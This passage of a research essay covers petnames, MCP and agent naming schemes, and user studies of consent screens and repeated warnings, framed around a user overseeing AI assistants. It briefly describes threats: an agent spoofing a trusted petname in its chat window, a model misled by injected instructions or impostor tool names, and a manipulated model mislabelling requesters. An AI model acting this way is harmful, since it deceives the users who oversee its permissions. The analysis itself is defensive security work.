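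It works only if the recipient already has a petname for the key. For other cases, Lemmer-Webber and colleagues use edge names, which one party shares with others. In their story, Dr. Nym telephones Ben, who has never saved her number. He has saved her daughter Alyssa and the university's faculty directory, and both have published a name for the number, so his phone shows "Alyssa ⇒ Jane Nym" and, in smaller letters, "Faculty ⇒ Dr. Nym". The part before each arrow is Ben's own petname for the source, so he can see who supplied each name.

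Later a pizzeria calls, and none of Ben's contacts has published a name for it. Caller ID gives the name as "Pizza Piano", but Ben has dealt with another branch of the same chain, so the phone displays "Pizza Piano.2" to keep him from confusing the two.

The idea of writing such names as a path comes from a rival system, SPKI/SDSI, but Lemmer-Webber and colleagues chose the arrow. Timothy Miller, a commenter on Schneier's blog, argued that SPKI/SDSI's chains of private names ("the key that Mark named Ms. Jones") already solved the problem of introductions. Mark Miller replied that the system had no rule for choosing which name to display, though he said this gap was not deep. The later petname design has both the chains and such a rule.

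*Implementation of a Petnames System in an existing chat application*, by Tallon, Lemmer-Webber and Farmer, describes adding petnames to Goblin Chat, a program in which users had chosen their own names and two could both be "Ben". Petnames needed only a table that the program could read in both directions. Edge names were the hardest part to build because they needed subscriptions, updates for people who had been offline, and a way to stop sharing. For privacy, the program does not tell recipients when someone stops sharing names with them; that person just seems to be offline. A recipient might therefore keep relying on a name that its author has withdrawn.

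### Where the security lies

Ferdous and colleagues write that the security of a petname system depends partly on how private the petnames are and how hard they are to mimic. Stiegler had already rejected the privacy requirement. When a reader of iang's post asked whether he was confusing security with secrecy, Stiegler answered that petnames are often easy to guess. The screen protects the user by visibly separating names she wrote herself from names that others supplied. Mark Miller made the same point on Schneier's blog, where he wrote that he calls his bank "bank" and asked how knowing this would help anyone attack him.

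Knowing a user's petnames would help an attacker who could draw in the place where petnames appear. Keeping them secret is therefore a second defence in case the display fails, and it adds little when the display is sound. Goblin Chat relies on the display for petnames. It puts a solid box around a petname, and marks a name that a user chose for herself with a dashed box and a question mark. It uses secrecy to help the viewer tell two users called Ben apart. For each Ben, it draws a small monster computed from his key and a secret number on the viewer's own machine. The number of possible monsters is limited, so if the picture depended on the key alone, an attacker could generate keys until one produced the right monster.

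With AI agents, secrecy is the weaker of the two foundations. An assistant that can read Ruth's settings or past prompts may learn her petnames, and it can write any text in its chat window, including "Home mail would like your permission". Stiegler's protection still works if the petname appears in a part of the screen that the agent can't write to. Wilcox-O'Hearn wanted the program that translates names to run locally and be loyal to its user. An AI assistant is poorly suited to that job because it is one of the parties Ruth needs to identify.

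### Two assistants with one nickname

Suppose the choir also uses an email assistant. A different company makes it, but it has the same nickname, "Mail Helper". Ruth oversees both assistants. The choir is planning a tour, and its assistant has passed some of the work to a booking agent called "Travel Desk".

A prompt reads "Mail Helper wants to share 12 messages with Travel Desk". Ruth assumes the messages are about the tour and allows it. But the request comes from the other assistant, the one with access to her private mailbox, so she gives her letters to the wrong company even though the prompt is accurate.

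With petnames, her software would hold this information:

| Key | Nickname | Ruth's petname | What her screen shows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K1 | Mail Helper | Home mail | Home mail |
| K2 | Mail Helper | Choir mail | Choir mail |
| K3 | Travel Desk | None | Choir mail ⇒ Travel Desk |

The prompt would now begin with "Home mail", which is enough to make her wonder why a booking agent would need her private mail. If she decides to disconnect that assistant, she can also find the right entry in the list of connected apps.

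The edge name helps Ruth less. If a stranger's email led the home assistant to deal with another agent called "Travel Desk", whose key is K4, she would see "Home mail ⇒ Travel Desk", and only the part before the arrow would differ from the name she knows. An edge name's reliability depends on how careful its supplier was, and a language model may accept a name because of an instruction in a text it read. If Ruth had given K3 a petname, such as "Tour bookings", K4 would stand out because it had none.

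This works only if the software takes each key from the connection itself. If it relied on the model to identify the requester, a confused or manipulated model could put "Choir mail" at the top of the prompt.

### From naming the holder to naming the powers

Ruth can see from the name "Home mail" who is asking, but she has to remember what she has allowed. She could also give a petname to the grant itself, so that each name stood for one holder, one set of permissions and one expiry date.

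Published work on petnames supports only part of this design. Tallon and colleagues note that things other than people, such as chatrooms, can have petnames. In the framework beneath Goblin Chat, a program can use an object only if it holds a reference to that object, so the reference both identifies the object and confers a power over it. Naming an object in such a system therefore comes close to naming a power. *A safe text-adventure UI and input syntax* proposes a notation for the objects a user operates on, in which `@bob` is a petname and `?cat` is a name the object gives itself. But none of these sources gives a petname to a grant held by an AI agent, and the rest of the design is inference from the rules for keys.

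The service that issues a grant would give it an unforgeable identifier, and Ruth might name it "Landlord letters until June". Every action under the grant would appear with that name. If the assistant later obtained more scopes, the result would be a new grant that needed a new identifier. The old petname would disappear, and Ruth would not recognize the expanded grant. Under MCP's incremental consent, by contrast, the holder keeps its name while its powers increase. Ruth could also give one assistant two grants with different names and cancel only one of them.

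This design has a weakness that petnames for people mostly lack. "Home mail" can hardly be false, but "read-only helper" is false if the grant includes sending. The one-to-one mapping guarantees that the name always refers to the same grant, but not that it describes the grant correctly. In Yee's terms, a badly chosen petname would preserve a mistake in P₁ and repeat it to Ruth at every prompt. Her software would have to show its own description of the permissions next to her petname, and that description would still omit authority that works through other programs, such as password resets by email.

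### Who vouches for an agent's name

Tools in the Model Context Protocol have had the weakest names. According to *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), applications choose servers mainly by name and description, and no central body controls the names, so an attacker could publish "mcp-github" to imitate "github-mcp". *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found 408 groups of packages whose names differed only in additions such as "-mcp" or "-mcp-server". In 80.6% of the groups, the packages had different maintainers. Users therefore can't infer the maker from the name, although these similar names aren't necessarily attacks, because several people may honestly write connectors for the same service.

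Software also confuses similar names. In *MCPSecBench* (2025), all three applications failed to distinguish a genuine tool from an impostor with a nearly identical name. A language model that selects a tool by its name is open to mimicry much as a person is. Stiegler's assumption that mimicry can't affect keys doesn't carry over to this case, because it relied on keys being handled only by computers, which compare them exactly. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) adds that some name clashes arise only when an application merges the tool lists of two servers, each of which is unambiguous alone. A server can also change a tool's definition after the model has read it, while keeping the tool's name.

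The official Model Context Protocol (MCP) Registry, still in preview, ties part of a server's name to an account or a domain. Under the protocol's rules, a publisher who logs in through GitHub gets a name that begins with `io.github.` and their username, while one who proves control of a domain gets a name that begins with that domain in reverse. The registry therefore relies on GitHub or the domain name system to establish who controls the first part of the name, but neither checks whether the publisher is the person a user believes it to be.

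Several proposals for naming whole agents also start from domains. Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, describe names of the form `ans://v1.0.0.sentiment-analyzer.example.com`. A registration authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, issues certificates, and records the registration in a log that nobody can change undetected. The draft opens with an attacker who uses a lookalike of a supplier's domain, with a valid certificate, to divert a $50,000 payment. But the minimum registration requires only control of a domain, so the impostor could apparently register too, and the log would accurately record that registration. Proof of the organization's legal identity is optional. The label that people are most likely to see, a display name of up to 64 characters, is not part of the identifier. The draft, which expired in October 2026, leaves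 how to allocate names and settle disputes to future work. GoDaddy, the domain registrar where Courtney works, has promised to submit the service to the Linux Foundation, according to *GoDaddy Pledges to Submit ANS Service to Linux Foundation*.

Other designs rely on a new authority. In *AgentDNS* (2025), names consist of an organization, a category and the agent's own name, and a root service verifies each organization. In *TessIndex* (2026), a central service assigns the identifiers. Ruth would have to trust these authorities as she now trusts domain registrars. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) identifies registrars as the central parties in any scheme that names agents by domain.

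Ledgers and distributed directories reduce this dependence without ending it. *Fetch.ai* (2025) describes a public ledger on which agents prove that they control their addresses, but the system links those addresses to ordinary domain names to earn people's trust. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) credits another system, the AGNTCY directory, with achieving all three corners of the triangle by attaching readable labels to a fingerprint computed from the agent's record. This combines names as a petname system does, except that somebody other than Ruth supplies the readable part. A signature on the record can show her who published the label, but she still has to decide whether to believe the label.

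Some of these names include a word for what the agent does. TessIndex has a field for this, and so did the first version of the *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025), though the second dropped it. In *Agent Identity URI Scheme* (2026), a trusted party can certify that an agent has the capability in its name, although the paper warns that attackers could register fake agents under popular capabilities. Certification is useful to someone looking for a translator, but Ruth can't learn from it what she has allowed the agent to do, because its public name is the same for all its users and each may have granted it different permissions.

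Any scheme must also settle how much an agent can change before it needs a new name. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) observes that today's agent identifiers often belong to short-lived instances, which cannot build up a reputation. Ruth would lose her petname for such an agent when the instance ended. In the second version of ANS, each software change requires a new version number and certificate, but the domain stays the same. Ruth would therefore lose a petname tied to the version at every update, but would keep one tied to the domain even if the model were completely replaced. Close faced the same choice with web sites. He tied petnames to the site's registered name and the authority that certified it, so that customers would keep their petname for a bank when it replaced its keys. The domain is probably the better choice for showing Ruth who the holder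 is, but her software would then need a separate way to show her that the agent behind the name has changed.

### Effort and first contact

Someone has to write the petnames. ianG (2013), in *Petnames & Zooko's triangle*, reported on a payment system designed around them in which too many things needed names, a problem he called "addressbook explosion". His users also needed to talk to each other about the same accounts, so he was exploring nicknames. These gave users a second set of names to keep apart from the first and made impersonation possible again, since anyone can call an account "Alice's shop". A person with a few assistants, each calling a dozen tools and sub-agents, would soon have similar problems. She could limit the work by naming only the agents to which she has granted authority directly, provided the system stops them from passing on more than they were given.

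Petnames help least at first contact, when Ruth makes the grant. She has no petname for the assistant yet and sees only a nickname on the consent screen, which apps with borrowed names exploit. If she connects an impostor and calls it "Home mail", her software will keep showing it as "Home mail" from then on. An impostor of something she already uses is easier to catch, because it appears without the petname she expects. For anything new, she needs an introduction from someone she trusts. In Lemmer-Webber and colleagues' story, Dr. Nym scans a code on a pizzeria's advertisement, and a business directory that checks its entries supplies the name.

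Even later on, the warning is something missing from the screen, and Ruth has to notice its absence. Ferdous and colleagues conclude by argument, without observing users, that a complete petname system would satisfy their principles of usable security, including a tolerable mental load. Tallon and colleagues list user testing among the things their work still lacks. The TrustBar experiment did test a related idea with people, using names and logos in the browser to identify web sites.

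## Experiments on names and consent screens

*Security and identification indicators for browsers against spoofing and phishing attacks* (Herzberg and Jbara, 2008) describes TrustBar, a browser extension that let users give their own name or logo to any web site with an encrypted connection. These labels worked much like petnames. If a user didn't assign one, TrustBar displayed the site's own name or logo, along with the authority that had certified the site.

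### Recognizing who is asking

Herzberg and Jbara ran usability experiments that compared TrustBar with the padlock, address and "https" prefix that most browsers already displayed. In any such comparison, participants who know they are looking for fakes are likely to study the labels more closely than Ruth would when she opens her mail.

Min Wu, Robert Miller and Simson Garfinkel (2006) reduced this problem by giving participants another job, handling email as someone's assistant, while a browser toolbar displayed information about each site they visited. The toolbars did little to protect people from well-made fakes. They displayed facts or software verdicts, not names that users had chosen, so the result doesn't show that TrustBar would fail too. It suggests that people busy with email may overlook or disregard a sign elsewhere on the screen.

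A more direct test of petnames would remove a label the user had chosen and see whether she noticed. Stuart Schechter and colleagues ran a similar test in 2007 on bank customers who had each picked a picture for the bank's login page to display. The researchers replaced the picture with a maintenance notice, and nearly all the participants using their own accounts typed in their passwords anyway. Petnames also rely on people noticing that something is missing. Ruth may be a little more likely to notice, because a petname in a permission prompt appears where she looks to see who is asking, while the bank's picture was an extra. This is a guess, since the experiment didn't test layout.

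People who read a public name, such as a web address, still have to know which one is right. Researchers at the University of Calgary asked 22 people to judge 16 web pages, first by any means they liked and then by looking at the address bar, where the browser highlighted the domain. Highlighting helped one type of participant somewhat and the others much less, even though the researchers had told them all where to look. A later study at Google tried several ways of displaying web addresses and found no significant differences between them.

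### Remembering what the screen listed

A consent screen also has to show what the requester wants. Tam, Reeder and Schechter, in *I’m Allowing What?*, compared 17 designs for such a request from a fictional Facebook app. They ran the experiment in August and September 2009 with 33 Facebook users, who saw the designs in random order. Four designs listed only the resources that the app could "access", such as photos or contact information. The other thirteen showed whether the app could see, change or add to each resource. Together, the 17 designs used paragraphs, outlines, tables, icons and pictures.

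Participants answered questions about whether the app could take a particular action on a particular resource. In the recall trials, a list with actions stayed on the screen for eight or four seconds and disappeared before the question appeared. Lists without actions stayed for half as long. In the search trials, participants read the question first and then looked for the answer on the screen.

Layout did not significantly affect recall. People searched the icon designs fastest, but the question showed them the icon to find, so they only had to match pictures. When asked which layout they would want for real decisions, 17 chose icons, 9 pictures and 7 tables. Nobody chose a paragraph or an outline, although people remembered those about as well as the others, so preferences are a poor guide to what people will retain.

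The list's contents mattered much more. Tam and colleagues scored each correct answer as 1, each wrong answer as −1 and each "not sure" as 0. Participants averaged 0.795 after seeing lists of resources for two seconds, but only 0.492 after seeing lists with actions for eight seconds. If nobody had answered "not sure", those scores would mean that about 90% and 75% of answers were correct, compared with 50% for guessing.

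This isn't a good argument for leaving out the actions. "Access your mail" is easy to remember because it leaves out whether the assistant may send or delete anything. Ruth could recall it perfectly and still not know what she had agreed to. Scores on the lists with actions fell as the number of pairs rose from three to eleven, so asking for fewer permissions is a better way to make a request memorable.

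Participants also did better in the four-second trials when a design gave each action followed by its resources ("see: photos, notes, events"), averaging 0.545, than when it gave each resource followed by its actions ("photos: see, change"), averaging 0.390. The questions themselves put the action first, which may have favoured designs in that order. Tam and colleagues thought that English might also favour this order, and that the result might not hold in other languages.

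These results all concern memory for words on a screen. Participants could answer correctly by remembering that "change" had appeared next to "notes", even if they had no idea what an app might do to their notes.

### Understanding what the words allow

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley studied whether people read permission lists and how they interpreted them. In 2011, Android phones displayed an app's permissions on the last page before installation, with a large category heading above each specific permission. The user could accept everything or cancel. The Berkeley team surveyed 308 users, then watched 25 others install a coupon app on their own phones in a coffee shop. The participants didn't know the study was about security.

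In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app. In person, 4 of 24 (17%) looked at them, ten knew the permissions list existed but didn't look, and ten didn't know it existed. With only 24 people in person, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 37%, but the agreement with the survey makes the estimate more credible.

The survey also included three multiple-choice questions about permissions. Of the 302 people who answered all three, only 8 (2.6%) got every one right. An answer counted as right only if the person ticked all the correct options and no others, and about a fifth of the answers met this standard. Another 17% included only some of the correct options, and 15% combined correct options with wrong ones. So in about a third of the answers, people partly understood the permission but thought it narrower or broader than it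 was.

People didn't do much better when they knew the app. When interviewers asked participants to explain the permissions of an app they had recently used, participants explained 39% correctly on average. They tended to rely on the headings. One permission, "Directly call phone numbers", appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money". In the survey, 30 people correctly said that it let an app place calls, and 27 thought it let an app charge purchases to their credit card.

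The Berkeley team recommended describing risks instead of resources, for example by replacing "full Internet access" with "use your data plan". They didn't test the new wording, and the "cost you money" heading suggests that it would have to be quite specific. Even specific wording can leave out a worse risk, since an app with internet access can also send the user's information to a stranger.

People found it especially hard to tell what an app could *not* do. Only 9 of 25 correctly answered whether their chosen app could send text messages without their knowledge. Of the 21 whose apps lacked that permission, 11 thought the app could send them. Some cited the permission for internet access, and others cited one about phone calls. To see that the app couldn't send text messages, they would have had to know that Android had a separate permission for it. A screen like Flickr's, which states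 what an app will not be able to do, addresses this directly, but the Berkeley team didn't test one.

Facebook's login consent screen separately listed each item of user data that a site asked to read, but it used a single phrase, "post to Facebook for you", for eight write permissions, which included adding and modifying photos and videos. A site that requested one of the eight received them all. When Robinson and Bonneau (*Cognitive Disconnect*, 2014) asked about this, Facebook's security staff replied that the broader set was easier for users to understand.

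Robinson and Bonneau tested this claim with 600 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Half saw a request for read permissions from an invented site called Hooli, and half saw a request for write permissions. They then ticked what they thought the site would be able to do. On average they identified 79.7% of the read permissions but only 25.9% of the write permissions. Fewer than one in ten realized that the site could add and modify photos.

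The comparison isn't entirely fair, because there were eight write permissions to find but only four or five read permissions. Someone who ticked four boxes could find nearly all the read permissions but at most half the write permissions. Write permissions may also be harder to understand for other reasons. Still, people found only about two of the eight, so it seems unlikely that the vague phrase was clearer.

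Participants seem to have guessed the details of the permissions from the site's name. Robinson and Bonneau showed about 300 more people the same write request, with real sites in place of Hooli. For the photo-sharing site Flickr, 22% thought the site could add and modify photos, compared with 5% for the anonymous messaging site iFlikeU. For the travel site TripAdvisor, 25% thought it could publish the places they visited, compared with 7% for iFlikeU.

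A holder's name can therefore mislead people about how much a grant covers, even when the name is genuine. If Ruth sees that "Mail Helper" requests permission to "manage your account", she will probably think of mail, not the choir's calendar. A petname such as "Home mail" would identify the assistant more reliably, but it could encourage the same mistake.

The results for reading were fairly good, but a further survey of 100 people showed a gap in understanding. Robinson and Bonneau asked them which photo albums the image site Imgur could see if they approved its request. Imgur could see all of them, but people generally recognized this only for public albums, not for albums they had restricted to friends or to themselves. They understood the word "photos" but assumed that their privacy settings still applied, and nothing on the screen corrected that assumption.

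### Whether better information changes decisions

In *An Online Experiment of Privacy Authorization Dialogues for Social Applications*, Wang, Grossklags and Xu tested new consent screens on people's real Facebook accounts. A browser extension replaced Facebook's screen with one of four new designs or left the original in place. The 250 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, were split evenly among the five versions.

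All four new designs had check boxes, so users could refuse individual items and still install the app. One design added a menu for choosing who could see the user's activity in the app. Another marked sensitive items, such as the user's email address and birthday, with a red "i". The combined design had both additions, and the fourth had neither.

| Screen | Installed the app | Information released, all participants | Information released, installers only |
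| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 84% | 84% | 100% |
| Check boxes | 74% | 58% | 79% |
| Check boxes and activity menu | 78% | 53% | 71% |
| Check boxes and red marks | 60% | 46% | 76% |
| Combined design | 60% | 41% | 71% |

Some of the fall in released information follows from the design, because people who installed the app through the original screen had to release everything, so any use of the check boxes would lower the figure. But the fact that people used the boxes is informative. People also spent about 28 seconds on the new screens, compared with 9 on the original, though part of that time went on working the controls and getting used to an unfamiliar page.

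Installations fell slightly, though not significantly, when people had only check boxes for refusing items they disliked. Wang and colleagues had expected this choice to make people more willing to install the app. As a side effect, the activity menu led people to release less information to the app itself, perhaps because the menu reminded them that others might be watching.

The evidence for the red marks is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper tests the drop in installations from 84% to 60% as if 84% were a known rate, but it is an estimate from only 50 people. If both figures are treated as estimates, the drop is still unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.008), but the difference between check boxes with red marks (60%) and check boxes alone (74%) is no longer significant. The evidence for the marks is stronger when the groups are combined, since 60 of 100 people installed the app with them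 and 76 of 100 without them (p ≈ 0.015).

None of these figures measures understanding. Someone may refuse an item marked in red because she has thought about the consequences, or simply because it is red. The app was also of little use to the participants, since it mainly let the researchers contact them about surveys. But if Ruth unticks "send mail", she loses a function she wants from her assistant.

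The Berkeley team advised against letting Android users refuse individual permissions until users understood the permissions better, arguing that it would add complexity without adding control. The Facebook experiment shows that people will use such choices, but not whether they use them well. A check box next to "manage settings" would probably not help Ruth, but one next to "permanently delete calendars" would help her even if she understood little else on the page, because she can recognize that she never wants that.

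Another approach is to show people the requested permissions before they choose how to sign in. People who sign in to a site through Google or Facebook normally see these permissions only after choosing which service to use. In *Influences of Displaying Permission-related Information on Web Single Sign-On Login Decisions*, Morkonda, Chiasson and van Oorschot (2023) showed 200 people the login page of one of four sites and asked how they would sign in. The researchers then showed participants what the site would request under each option and asked again.

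Before seeing this information, people mostly explained their choices by convenience and habit. Afterwards, 56 of the 200 changed their choice, 48 of them to an option the researchers had ranked as more private. The clearest reason to switch was at the shopping site Rakuten, where signing in through Google included a request for access to the user's email messages. The number who chose Google there fell from 25 of 50 to 10. The overall shift was significant for Rakuten and the *New York Times*, but not for Airbnb or the Canadian broadcaster CBC.

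The second question also added a separate option to have Apple hide the user's real name and email address from the site. At the *New York Times*, 14 people chose it and every other option lost users. At Rakuten, the options already on the list gained some users too. Morkonda and colleagues also drew people's attention to privacy minutes before asking what they would do, and did not observe what they did on a real site.

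### One request in several forms

The designs in these experiments would present the assistant's request for Ruth's mail and calendars quite differently:

| Design | What Ruth might see | What could go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resources only | "Access your mail and calendars" | She doesn't learn that it can send or delete |
| One broad phrase | "Manage your account for you" | She guesses the details from the assistant's name |
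| Actions with resources | "Read: mail, calendars. Send: mail. Permanently delete: calendars" | A longer list is harder to remember, and "calendars" may not make her think of the choir's |
| General risk | "Could affect your privacy" | She imagines the wrong harm, or ignores a warning that fits every app |
| Specific risk | "Could delete calendars that other people share with you" | She may take the one example for the only danger |
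| Item-by-item choice | The list of actions and resources, with a box for each | She may refuse something the assistant needs, or leave every box as it was |

The experiments best support a list of actions with their resources. A reasonable screen for Ruth would add check boxes and one or two specific risks to that list, though none of these studies tested the combination. The screen would also leave out the assistant's wider authority, such as its ability to reset passwords by email.

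In all of these comparisons, the researchers asked what an app could do, and sometimes who was requesting access, but not how long the access would last or whether people could tell later that it was still in force. A participant could therefore answer every question correctly without showing that the grant was legible to her.

### Attention outside the laboratory

The best argument for improving consent screens is that people have mostly had bad ones. If every app seems to ask for something dangerous under a heading such as "Personal information", people have little reason to read the list. The Berkeley team suspected that these broad headings had reduced attention as well as understanding. If the team was right, low attention is partly a result of poor design and could rise if the screens contained useful information.

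Some evidence suggests that modest changes help. *Browser Interfaces and Extended Validation* describes a redesign of the windows in which a browser explains a site's security certificate. In a test with 40 participants, the redesign significantly improved confidence, ease of finding information and ease of understanding. In *User Perception of Facebook App Data Access*, Golbeck and Mauriello found that people knew too little about what data Facebook apps could access. After the researchers gave them more information, their understanding and concern increased, though many still did not grasp the full extent of the access.

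The objection to these experiments is that the researchers already had participants' attention. Tam's participants spent two hours looking at permission lists because that was the task. Robinson and Bonneau acknowledge that their questions may have made people read more carefully than usual and suggested possibilities they would not otherwise have considered. If only 17% of people look at a permission list, even perfect wording would directly help at most that 17%, unless it also persuaded more people to look.

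Egelman's *My Profile Is My Password, Verify Me!* (2013) supports the objection. In a laboratory experiment on signing in through Facebook, Egelman varied the layout of the consent screen, the amount of data requested and the trustworthiness of the site. None of these had an observable effect, probably because people didn't read the screen. Yet 15% refused to sign in through Facebook, citing privacy. 88% of participants broadly understood what data the sites would collect, which they seem to have learned from earlier logins.

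This is less reassuring for new kinds of permission. By 2013 many people had signed in through Facebook often enough to know roughly what it involved. Someone connecting her first AI assistant has no such experience, and what she learned from signing in to websites could mislead her, because those sites mostly got access to her profile, while the assistant would be able to act in her name.

It is hard to say why the new Facebook screens changed decisions when Egelman's variations did not. The new screens looked unfamiliar and had controls to operate, which may have made people stop. The instructions may also have contributed. Wang and colleagues told participants that they could learn more about the app on the installation page before deciding whether to continue, and that they would be paid the same either way. An ordinary login button doesn't invite people to deliberate like this. The experiment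 shows that a redesigned screen can influence people who have been invited to think about it, on their own accounts and with real consequences. It doesn't show how many would stop to think without the invitation, or after the design had become familiar.

A screen can also help people who never read it, if others read it and pass on what they find. In the Berkeley interviews, 22 of the 25 participants looked at reviews before installing the coupon app, and six said they had learned about permissions from reviews or news reports. A reviewer could warn Ruth that an assistant asks for permission to delete calendars, but wouldn't know that one of the calendars she can open belongs to her choir.

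## Experiments and field counts on repeated prompts

Ruth sees a consent screen once, but her assistant may ask her to approve individual actions many times a day. Even if she understands the first prompt, she may not look at the hundredth. Most of the evidence on repeated prompts comes from browser warnings and phone permissions, which people were clicking through before AI agents existed.

"Consent fatigue" is the usual name for what happens when people face too many requests, but it covers at least three explanations. People may stop noticing a familiar prompt, which is called habituation. They may tire, because each decision takes effort and leaves less for the next. Or they may reasonably judge that most prompts are not worth the time to read.

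| Explanation | Attention should fall | Attention should return | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Habituation | As the same prompt, or one like it, repeats | After a break, or when the prompt looks different | Show prompts less often, and make serious ones look unlike the rest |
| Tiredness | As decisions add up, even if every prompt looks new | After rest | Ask for fewer decisions, especially in long sessions |
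| Reasonable judgement | As false alarms add up | When prompts are right more often, quicker to read, or about something that matters more | Remove needless prompts and shorten the others |

Asking less often should help under all three explanations, so if it worked, that wouldn't show which one is right. Changing only a prompt's appearance is a better test, because it should reduce habituation but do little for someone who is tired or has decided that prompts are a waste of time.

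### Brain responses to repeated warnings

Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, showed people security warnings while scanning their brains. The response in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply by the second showing and kept falling. It fell less for "polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance, and an experiment that tracked mouse movements gave a similar result. In an earlier scanner study, Anderson, Vance and colleagues found that the response also declined for pictures of ordinary software, but more steeply for security warnings. They concluded that habituation comes from how the brain works and not from laziness.

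Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, scanned 15 people on five consecutive days and tried to separate habituation from tiredness. Each day the participants saw 40 warnings four times each and rated how serious they were. Half the warnings always looked the same. The other half appeared in four versions: with a symbol, on a red background, jiggling, or zooming in. The researchers mixed in pictures of ordinary software, 20 of them new each day. A tired person should respond less to everything, including new pictures, so the responses to new pictures gave a baseline for measuring the effect of repetition.

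Responses fell with repetition, both within a session and over the week. Eye tracking showed that participants' eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points per warning on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention only partly recovered overnight. Changing warnings held attention better than unchanging ones. Tiredness can't easily explain that difference, because the same people saw both kinds in random order.

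Participants missed nothing by looking less at the repeated warnings, because the warnings contained nothing new. Skimming a permission prompt is riskier because its frame stays the same while the recipient or the attachment changes. In a 2013 experiment that Vance and colleagues summarize, only 14% of participants immediately noticed when the contents of a rapidly repeated message changed.

### Three weeks of app warnings

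Vance and colleagues also tested whether people act differently as warnings repeat. For three working weeks, 102 students downloaded and ranked three apps a day on their own Android phones, using an app store that the researchers secretly ran. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The students had passed a quiz on four forbidden permissions, such as "Delete your photos", and knew that they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many apps that requested these permissions. The warning's design stayed the same for 55 students and changed each time for the other 47.

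Both groups began by refusing 87% of the apps with forbidden permissions. By the end, the group with the fixed design refused 55% and the group with the changing design refused 76%. The students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average.

The groups had the same task and faced similar numbers of decisions, so habituation is the best explanation for the 21-point gap between them. The changing designs included animations, which might have worked by being more striking, but then the groups should have differed at the start. Even the group with the changing design became 11 points less careful, and any of the three explanations could account for that. The apps were safe, so students who ignored a warning suffered no harm and had some reason to think the warnings exaggerated.

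A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds that a student would refuse a risky app. This estimate is uncertain (two-sided p-value of about 0.06), but it agrees with the overnight recovery seen in the scanner.

The students had an easier job than Ruth, since they only had to look for four phrases they had already learned. Changing the design of genuine prompts every time could also make it harder for her to spot a fake one, a risk the experiment didn't measure. A sensible compromise would be to keep her petname for the assistant in a fixed place and vary how the prompt presents the action.

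The evidence on tiredness is thinner. The scanner study controlled for it but didn't measure how much it contributes. To measure that, researchers would have to vary how many unrelated decisions people made before seeing the same prompt. Large experiments on consent don't necessarily do this. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz and colleagues, 2019) tested versions of a cookie notice on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site, varying its position, the number of choices and the way it nudged people. Researchers observing one site can compare notices, but they can't tell how many others a visitor has already dismissed that day.

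### Warnings that look like other warnings

People can also become used to a prompt they have never seen if it resembles something they usually dismiss. Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008), in *You've Been Warned*, had 60 people buy small items from Amazon and eBay in a laboratory, then sent them fake emails about the orders. The links led to fake login pages, where most participants saw a browser warning.

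| Warning | Participants | Entered login details |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firefox, blocking | 20 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer, blocking | 20 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer, non-blocking | 10 | 9 |
| None | 10 | 9 |

A blocking warning stopped people from using the page until they made a choice. The non-blocking warning was a small box that could take five seconds to appear and vanished if the person was typing. Six of the ten people assigned the non-blocking warning missed it at least once, and the group did no better than people who got no warning.

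Firefox's warning and Internet Explorer's blocking warning both blocked the site, so blocking can't explain why Firefox's did better. Internet Explorer used a similar page for faulty security certificates, which are common on harmless sites. Half the people who saw its blocking warning said they recognized it, compared with a fifth of the Firefox group. Across all the groups, people who recognized a warning were less likely to read it fully (r = −0.31) and more likely to ignore it (r = 0.51). These correlations may partly reflect other differences between the browsers, especially since participants used the browser they already had and no Firefox user ignored the warning.

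Egelman and colleagues attribute the ignored warnings largely to habituation, but some participants' reasons sound more like judgement. One said the warning had been a false alarm every time they had seen it before. Another reasoned that a page with an option to continue couldn't be about anything very bad.

Two people escaped the fraud without reading the warning. They closed it and clicked the email link again four or five times, then gave up because they thought the site was broken. An unread warning can therefore protect someone if the easiest response is the safe one. With Ruth's assistant, the easiest response is usually "allow", because refusing leaves her task unfinished.

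Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, found signs outside the laboratory of the same transfer between dialogs. They showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool one of twelve versions of a consent dialog. People were less likely to agree when the request was polite or the buttons presented the decision as voluntary. The more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more blindly they accepted it. Böhme and Köpsell suggest that licence agreements had trained people to accept, but they did not measure this training. People who took the dialog for a licence may also have reasonably expected that they couldn't use the program without accepting.

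On a phone, an assistant's prompts will appear among many similar notifications. Vance and colleagues cite an analysis of 40,191 Android users who received nearly 26 notifications a day on average. If the prompt to send Ruth's bank details looks like those notifications, she may already be used to it the first time it appears.

### What reading costs

A fully alert person might still skip a prompt. *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) argues that people who reject security advice are often rational. Advice is worth following only if the effort it takes is less than the harm it prevents, averaged over everyone who follows it. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours. The average loss is six minutes per user per year, so even a daily precaution that prevented every attack would have to take less than a second to be worthwhile.

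The same calculation works for Ruth's prompts, with invented numbers. Her assistant sends 40 prompts a day and she needs six seconds to read each one properly, which takes about 24 hours a year. One of the year's 14,600 prompts would let through an action that takes her ten hours to fix, and careful reading would catch it four times out of five. On average, she spends 24 hours a year reading prompts to save eight hours of fixing. Reading would save time overall only if it took less than two seconds per prompt.

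| Ruth's situation | Reading time per year at 6 seconds each | Hours saved per year | Longest reading time that pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 prompts a day, ten-hour harm | 24 | 8 | 2 seconds |
| 2 prompts a day, ten-hour harm | 1.2 | 8 | 39 seconds |
| 40 prompts a day, hundred-hour harm | 24 | 80 | 20 seconds |

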